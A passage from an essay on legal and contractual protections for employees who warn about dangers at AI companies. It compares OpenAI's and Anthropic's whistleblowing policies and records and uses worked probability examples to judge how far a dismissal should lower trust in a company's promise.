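| **Evidence of danger**, such as failed safety tests | The company may not sue | The company may not sue if official channels do not exist or have failed |
| **Technical secrets** needed to understand the danger | The company may not sue | The company may sue |
| **Weights, attack instructions or unrelated secrets** | The company may sue unless the regulator or board asked for them | The company may sue |

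The researcher who publishes only test results after a regulator has ignored her would keep her $2.3 million, except for what she loses by being fired. If she also publishes the model's weights, she risks the full $5 million judgment.

Real documents mix these kinds of information, and a frightened employee may misjudge what she needs to include. For honest mistakes, a law could let the company get a court order to remove the technical secrets but cap the damages, for example at one year's salary. With that cap, the researcher who lost in court would owe $400,000 and still have $1.4 million after paying for her defence. A spy or a rival's new recruit would get no cap, because neither could honestly claim to be warning anyone.

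The law should protect warnings based on how serious the danger is, even if the conduct breaks no company policy. A draft report on AI policy in California seemed to suggest protecting warnings about dangerous conduct only when it broke the company's own policies. LawAI objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since each new safety promise would give staff another protected subject to report.

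### The Right to Warn principles

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks companies to accept four principles, which go further than the minimum. Saunders, who signed it, has explained what kind of information each principle covers and given examples of good and bad behaviour at an imaginary company, AICorp.

| What the company promises | Information covered | Good example | Bad example |
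|---|---|---|---|
| **To allow criticism:** no non-disparagement agreements about risk, and no threat to vested benefits | Public facts and personal opinions | None given | OpenAI's exit agreements |
| **To provide an anonymous channel** to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Confidential information about the concern | A report goes to every board member, a regulator and a technical expert in government at the same time | An employee submits unrelated technical secrets, hoping that they will leak |
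| **To support open criticism**, including in public | Confidential information, but not trade secrets | Staff post every month about how safety work is going, including its failures | The company quietly reprimands staff whose posts are negative |
| **Not to retaliate for publication** after other processes have failed | All confidential information about the concern | An employee waits 30 days for an answer, then tells a reporter no more than necessary | An employee ignores a working channel and posts technical secrets |

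The examples include limits on employees as well as companies. Saunders disapproves, for instance, of a worker who uses the monthly posts to attack her manager over something unrelated to the systems she is building. He describes the principles as a direction for laws and policies, which would need more precise wording.

His proposal for an independent body could reduce the need to publish secrets. The body would have to keep the details confidential, but if it received several reports about the same problem, it could announce that the company was not behaving responsibly. This would give the public a credible warning while revealing almost nothing to an attacker.

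The main dispute is about publishing confidential information. Achiam said that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that a narrower promise about discussing risk without confidential material would have been enough. This overstates what the signatories asked for, since under the letter people should avoid revealing more than they need to and should first use an adequate anonymous channel where one exists. But Achiam is right that the employee will, at first, be the one who decides whether the channel was adequate and the disclosure necessary.

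Hilton answers that outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a company keeps its safety commitments. He praises the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks, as thorough. But if commercial pressure leaves the team too little time to carry it out, the employees who notice can tell only the company.

thezvi rejects Achiam's description but agrees that protection for publishing secrets "goes too far", and would press companies to accept the rest of the letter. The minimum is a compromise on this point. It lets the company fire someone who publishes confidential evidence, while the letter would forbid that once other processes had failed.

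Saunders wants publication as a fallback because it would give companies a reason to build internal channels that work. The compromise weakens that incentive because a company could still fire anyone who goes public. The minimum could restore some of the pressure by letting a company sue over public disclosures of evidence only if it already had an independent channel and had answered the report in time.

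### A ban on every form of retaliation

LawAI argues that a general ban would barely burden AI companies. They could release the same products without extra paperwork, and would only have to not retaliate against people who lawfully report wrongdoing to the government. Even some commentators who usually oppose regulation, including Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Dean Ball, welcomed SB 53's whistleblower protections.

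A general ban also deals with the most obvious weakness of the minimum. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* observes that few workers can afford to risk their livelihoods, even for the public good. The researcher in the example keeps $2.3 million after being fired, so she can speak out more easily than most. A colleague in the same job with only $50,000 in savings would also keep everything she owned, but might be unable to pay her rent after a few months.

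The general ban is clearly better for internal reports and reports to a regulator, which do not expose the company's secrets to rivals or the public. LawAI's argument is weaker when an employee publishes information. "Refraining from retaliation" could then place a real burden on the company, which might have to keep showing unreleased models to someone who has just given a newspaper information about the last one. The minimum is most useful for these disclosures, because many people who support whistleblowers would still let the company fire the employee.

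### Leaving it to contracts

Companies and employees could also settle the matter by contract. LawAI notes that US law strongly values freedom of contract, so competent adults may usually sign away their rights unless doing so violates an important public policy. A company knows better than Congress which of its secrets are dangerous, so it could write a covenant to fit them, and offering one might attract safety researchers. OpenAI dropped its vesting cliff while it was competing for staff, which shows that companies improve their terms when recruits have a choice.

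But a recruit can only compare terms that she can read. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no public whistleblowing policies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Mistral. It adds that OpenAI, the only exception, had published its policy under public pressure. Even where the terms are available, LawAI observes that very few people seriously consider turning down a job because of the paperwork. A new recruit is thinking about the work and the pay, and doesn't expect to find a danger that she will need to report.

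Even if recruits were better informed, an employee might accept a higher salary in return for silence, and both she and the company might be satisfied. The people a dangerous model could harm have no part in that bargain and receive nothing from it. Competition for staff might produce generous contracts, but it gives neither side much reason to consider those people.

Donors could reduce the financial cost of speaking out without changing any law or contract. *AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests covering half of what whistleblowers lose, so that they take "a hit but not a huge one". If the company only fired the researcher, donors would pay her $850,000, which might well change her decision. If it sued her and won, they would owe her $2.75 million, but most of that would go to the company and she would still be $450,000 in debt.

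## Whether a company's promise can be believed

Until lawmakers adopt the minimum or something stronger, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may have only her company's promise to rely on. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to retaliate. Whether she should believe them depends on how they have treated other people, exactly what they promised, and what they would lose by breaking their word.

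### OpenAI's record since 2024

On 18 May 2024, the day after Vox revealed that departing employees could lose their vested equity, Sam Altman apologised on X. According to AIWI, he promised that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and said he had not known that its documents allowed this. Within days Vox published documents with his signature that did allow it. Either his apology was false or he had signed the documents without reading them, in which case he was in no position to give assurances about the company's contracts.

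OpenAI then wrote to former staff to release them from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. Some releases were weaker than others. Beth Barnes of METR described hers in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. In an informal email, OpenAI said it would release her from two provisions of her exit agreement, although it had released some people from the whole agreement. It also said that it "does not intend to enforce" the same provisions elsewhere. Unlike a release, that statement leaves the obligation in place, and OpenAI could change its mind. If OpenAI then sued her, she could argue that she had relied on its email, but a court would look for a clear promise, and a statement of intent may not be one.

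AIWI counted five people who had publicly confirmed their release, out of perhaps more than 500 who signed. That is weak evidence that the others are still bound, because most of them had little reason to announce a release.

In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI about its treatment of staff, including whether it followed the strict non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy that October and said it had long had one. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questions how much of the policy was public relations, given the earlier row. But critics can hold a company to a published policy even if the company published it to repair its image.

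In January 2026 OpenAI replaced this three-page policy with a 13-page one. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive at any leading AI company and found that it at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

Nine months later OpenAI fired the three safety researchers. Huo reports that the company has repeatedly denied retaliation. But it has not published the findings of the "thorough investigation" it mentioned in the statement CBS News quoted.

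The letter from 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar, dated 29 October, in effect asked for them. Constantin reports that it contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI could fire them for it. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. It is unclear whether OpenAI has answered. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), Casar had already found OpenAI's reply to his August letter insufficient, partly because the company had not released the logs of the Hugging Face attack.

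OpenAI's record looks better on the narrow promises, which outsiders can check. Since May 2024, nobody has publicly reported losing vested equity or being sued over an old exit agreement. The dispute is about the broad promise not to retaliate, and most of the evidence on that is in OpenAI's own files.

### Anthropic's record and Coxon's resignation

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had included such terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US, and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity. If so, someone who refused to sign a severance agreement could lose severance pay but nothing she had already earned.

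McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could say they had signed one. A commenter replied that this seemed to be a lie, because the agreements they knew of had plainly forbidden people from saying so. McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic does not deny having offered confidential agreements, and that everyone is now free to mention theirs. Anthropic started dropping the terms about two weeks after the scandal at OpenAI, before its own agreements were discussed publicly. But if the commenter is right, Anthropic described those agreements too favorably.

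In November 2025 Anthropic planned to share more about its whistleblowing policy soon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The policy it published in December covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it describes only the channel for breaches of the scaling policy as anonymous.

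Reports of such breaches go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when the policy came out, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. An employee who objects to a decision that both of them supported may therefore have no independent person to report to. AIWI praises Anthropic as the first company to publish its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That praise is a little generous, since SB 53 began to require an anonymous channel two weeks later.

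Jacob Coxon's resignation tested how Anthropic treats critics. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies on 8 September 2026 of concentrating on beating each other. His post on X soon had more than 115 million views, according to Axios. There is no public sign that Anthropic took action against him.

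This is only weak reassurance, because Anthropic had few ways to hurt him. He had already left, he had no vested Anthropic shares to cancel, and he had stated only opinions and public facts, which gave the company little to sue over. Anthropic could have warned other employers against him, but outsiders probably wouldn't have found out.

Colleagues who agreed with Coxon ran a greater risk because they still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control (Fortune, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also posted in support. No report suggests that Anthropic punished either of them.

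But Hubinger and Marks are both senior and would be hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how a shortage of top researchers, some with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, gives them great power over their companies. A junior engineer has much less. Hubinger and Marks also stated opinions, whereas OpenAI accuses the people it fired of mishandling sensitive information. Anthropic has not publicly faced a case like that, so nobody knows whether it would behave differently.

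### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies had published a whistleblowing policy by January 2026, according to AIWI. They may well have internal rules, especially since SB 53 took effect, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken rules they haven't seen.

The Future of Life Institute also scores companies on whether they have said that their agreements cannot stop staff from blowing the whistle on safety. In the scores AIWI cites, Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0. The scores measure what a company has said, so a zero is not evidence that it has punished anyone.

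Google DeepMind has one favourable case: Neel Nanda signed the 2024 open letter on a right to warn while working there, and he still works there, leading a team that studies what AI models learn internally. Like Hubinger, he revealed no secrets. Timnit Gebru's disputed departure from Google and the company's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell are unfavourable cases, but they are older and happened in a different research group.

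Of the five companies, only Meta is publicly known to be seeking damages from a former employee for criticising it. That employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams, wrote a book that is mostly not about AI, but an AI researcher at Meta would be unwise to assume that the company would treat a book about its models more gently. The main evidence on xAI is Devin Kim's lawsuit, and no court has yet tested his allegations.

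### What the published policies promise

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Firing** | Forbidden by name after a good-faith report inside the company or to an authority | Forbidden as retaliation after a report of a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| **Loss of equity** | Not named in the policy, but OpenAI promised in 2024 never to cancel vested units | No specific promise reported, though Anthropic says it never tied vested equity to silence |
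| **Lawsuit** | Not named. Most former staff may now criticise the company, but not reveal trade secrets | Anthropic says its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety |
| **Blacklisting** | Not named | No specific promise reported |

OpenAI's policy (2026) defines retaliation as any "adverse action" taken against someone for using the policy or to discourage people from raising concerns. This is broad enough to include firing, loss of equity, lawsuits and blacklisting. But its examples are dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and isolation, all of which happen to people who still work there. The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services to OpenAI, and mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. So the promise may not cover someone in San Francisco whom OpenAI sues or blacklists after they resign.

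In some ways, OpenAI's policy protects current staff more than the law does. It covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm, even if nobody has broken a law. Staff may also go to a regulator or to Congress without telling the company first. If the engineer in the earlier examples worked at OpenAI, the policy would probably cover both of her reports, including the one about a danger that California law might not cover.

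However, an outside safety group is not an authority, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. It also lists the use of non-approved communication channels, which might cover the disappearing messages that OpenAI reportedly found on the researchers' phones. OpenAI could therefore have fired all three for their contacts with outside evaluators and still claim to have kept its promise. OpenAI says it still bans revealing trade secrets because the technology is important for national security.

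Both companies' channels encourage staff to raise concerns internally, which can be risky. AIWI notes that about three-quarters of the SEC's successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, but so had the people in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The two groups are not really comparable, but if they were, someone who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as someone who did not. A higher risk makes sense, because an employer can hardly punish a person for a report it does not know about.

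### How much one dismissal should change belief

Suppose an observer is 70% sure that a company keeps its promise not to retaliate, and then learns that it has fired a critic. Imagine 1,000 such companies, each with one critic on its staff. 700 of them keep their promises and 300 do not.

Companies that keep their promises sometimes dismiss critics too, for instance for poor work. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 companies are promise-keepers, so an observer starts out 70% confident that any one of them will keep its word. If 5% of the promise-keepers and 40% of the promise-breakers would dismiss a critic, then 35 promise-keepers and 120 promise-breakers do so. Only 35 of these 155 companies keep their word, so after a dismissal the observer's confidence should fall from 70% to about 23%.

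But safety researchers handle sensitive information, so even an honest company may have to dismiss them more often. If promise-keepers dismiss a critic in 20% of cases, 140 of them do so, along with the same 120 promise-breakers. The observer's confidence that the company keeps its promises falls only to about 54%.

All the figures are invented, but they show why reasonable people draw different conclusions from the same dismissal. People who believe the three researchers' statement that the investigation was unprecedented will lean towards the first calculation, while those who think that researchers in contact with outside groups often reveal too much will lean towards the second. The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right.

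Keeping a critic on is also weak evidence. In the first set of figures, 665 companies that keep their promises and 180 that break them do not dismiss their critics, so seeing a company keep a critic on raises the observer's confidence in its promise from 70% to 79%. Anthropic's decision to keep Hubinger and Marks on should therefore make people slightly more confident in the company.

Several dismissals are stronger evidence than a single one if the company decided on them separately. On the more forgiving figures, three separate dismissals would reduce confidence from 70% to 54%, then 37%, then 23%. OpenAI's firing of the three researchers in October 2026 should probably count as little more than one case, because the company fired them at the same time and on related grounds. The firings of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Beiermeister were separate decisions.

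An observer should also count critics who kept their jobs. On the same figures, it takes between two and three of them to offset one dismissal. Newspapers rarely report that a company did not fire somebody, so an outsider who relies on the news will be too pessimistic. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the petition on pacing AI are not a fair comparison, because signing alongside hundreds of others is much less likely to provoke a company than sending an awkward email to the board.

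A lawsuit would be clearer evidence if the company had promised not to bring one. A company that intends to keep its promise might still sue by mistake, perhaps because it misread its own covenant. If promise-keepers would sue in 0.5% of cases and promise-breakers in 10%, a single lawsuit would reduce confidence that the company keeps its promise from 70% to about 10%. The absence of a lawsuit would raise that confidence only to 72%, because even promise-breakers seldom sue. A company therefore can't earn much trust just by not suing, and would have to bind itself in some other way.

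### Ways to bind a company

AIWI warns that an internal policy does not normally give staff enforceable rights, and at-will clauses usually preserve the company's freedom to dismiss them. A contract term could change that. In *Guz v. Bechtel*, the California Supreme Court noted that most courts do not let an implied promise override a signed at-will clause, so the new term would have to say expressly that it overrides the clause.

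A term that only forbids retaliation would leave the employee to prove the company's motive. A stronger term would make all her unvested shares vest if the company dismissed her within a year of a protected report, unless it proved serious misconduct. The senior researcher in the earlier example would then keep $1.5 million of the $1.7 million she would otherwise lose if fired. This would discourage firing and the loss of equity that comes with it. But the term would fail if "misconduct" included any unauthorised contact with outsiders, and it would tempt people who expected to lose their jobs to file a report first.

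A *covenant not to sue* protects employees from lawsuits, but not from firing, loss of equity or blacklisting. It should also cover arbitration and former staff, whose old contracts remain in force. Even a well-written covenant binds only those who sign it, so a manager whom a researcher had called reckless could still sue her for defamation in his own name.

She may also need money to use the covenant, because somebody has to show the court that it applies. The company could promise to *pay her legal costs*, starting when its lawyers first write to her. That would have spared Tyler Shultz's parents their legal bill. It would also help an employee who wants to challenge her dismissal. But if the company controls the money, it will refuse to pay when it thinks her disclosure was improper. It could avoid this by giving, say, $1 million in advance to an independent trustee, who would pay her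 lawyer while the dispute continued. The sum would be too small to deter a large AI company from suing, but it would let her fight the case instead of settling.

An *outside investigator* could help with the hardest problem in firing cases, which is establishing the motive. At OpenAI, an investigator could have checked the three researchers' accounts against the company's records. Investigators offer little protection against blacklisting, because they could look for messages to other employers but would probably miss a phone call.

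The investigator needs to start before the dismissal and publish at least a conclusion. Under OpenAI's current policy, its own teams investigate misconduct and report to the appropriate manager, who helps decide the outcome. The company says its reviews of AI safety concerns are not formal investigations. Even an outside investigator can fail if the company limits what they may examine. Casar said he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the Hugging Face investigation.

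*Published case counts* would supply the numbers missing from the calculation. Suppose 50 employees raise safety concerns in one year and 10 of them have left a year later, compared with 10% of similar colleagues. At that rate, about five of the 50 would be expected to leave, and ten or more would leave by chance only about one time in 40, so the company would need to explain the difference. The figures would not prove that it had fired any particular person unfairly, and people who raise concerns may be unhappier and more likely to resign anyway. A company could also hide a dismissal by paying the person to resign, unless it had to count every departure.

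Case counts can show a pattern of firing, but not blacklisting, which happens outside the company. They also leave out anonymous reporters, because the company cannot track what happens to them. Anthropic has gone furthest here by committing to monitor and review how well its policy works. AIWI notes that Anthropic has informally shared some figures in a review with METR, and would be the first AI company to publish them regularly if it chose to.

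All these devices need *limits on amendment*, because a promise is worth little if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had told its managers that it would offer them job security as long as its business plan did not materially change. It withdrew the policy after about five years without showing that the plan had materially changed. The California Supreme Court sided with the company, holding that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and leaves vested benefits alone.

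OpenAI has already changed its promise on anonymity. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used its anonymous line. The 2026 version says that OpenAI will respect requests for anonymity and that it cannot access the metadata that would identify a reporter. A technical barrier may protect people better than a ban, but the new wording does not clearly forbid managers from using a report's details to guess who wrote it.

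A company could agree that no change to its promise will apply to anything an employee learned or disclosed before the change. This would help most against lawsuits and loss of equity, which can come years after a disclosure. It would help less against firing, because a company could announce the change, wait, and dismiss the employee over her next report.

### The "morally binding" accord

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It contains four commitments, including one on outside evaluation, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Koch, who helps run AIWI, argues that the accord leaves AI companies to police themselves.

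The accord creates only a moral duty, so nobody could enforce it in court. An employee could not use it to recover her job or her shares, and an evaluator could not use it to demand a document. The contract term and the covenant, by contrast, give someone the right to enforce the promise.

Public commitments still have some force, because breaking them can damage a company's reputation and drive staff away. OpenAI backed down over vested equity in 2024 without a court order. Curi reports that in 2026 Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some of OpenAI's researchers had criticised. Public pressure can work against a lawsuit or a threat to equity, if the person targeted makes it public. It is much weaker when the company has a plausible reason for a dismissal, and it cannot work against blacklisting that nobody has discovered.

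The accord had its first test within two days, when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, its contact for METR. Altman had said on 12 September that giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. OpenAI may not have violated the accord as written, since it had given METR access and could appoint another contact. Under a binding version, Korbak or METR could have asked an arbitrator to decide whether answering METR's questions was part of his job.
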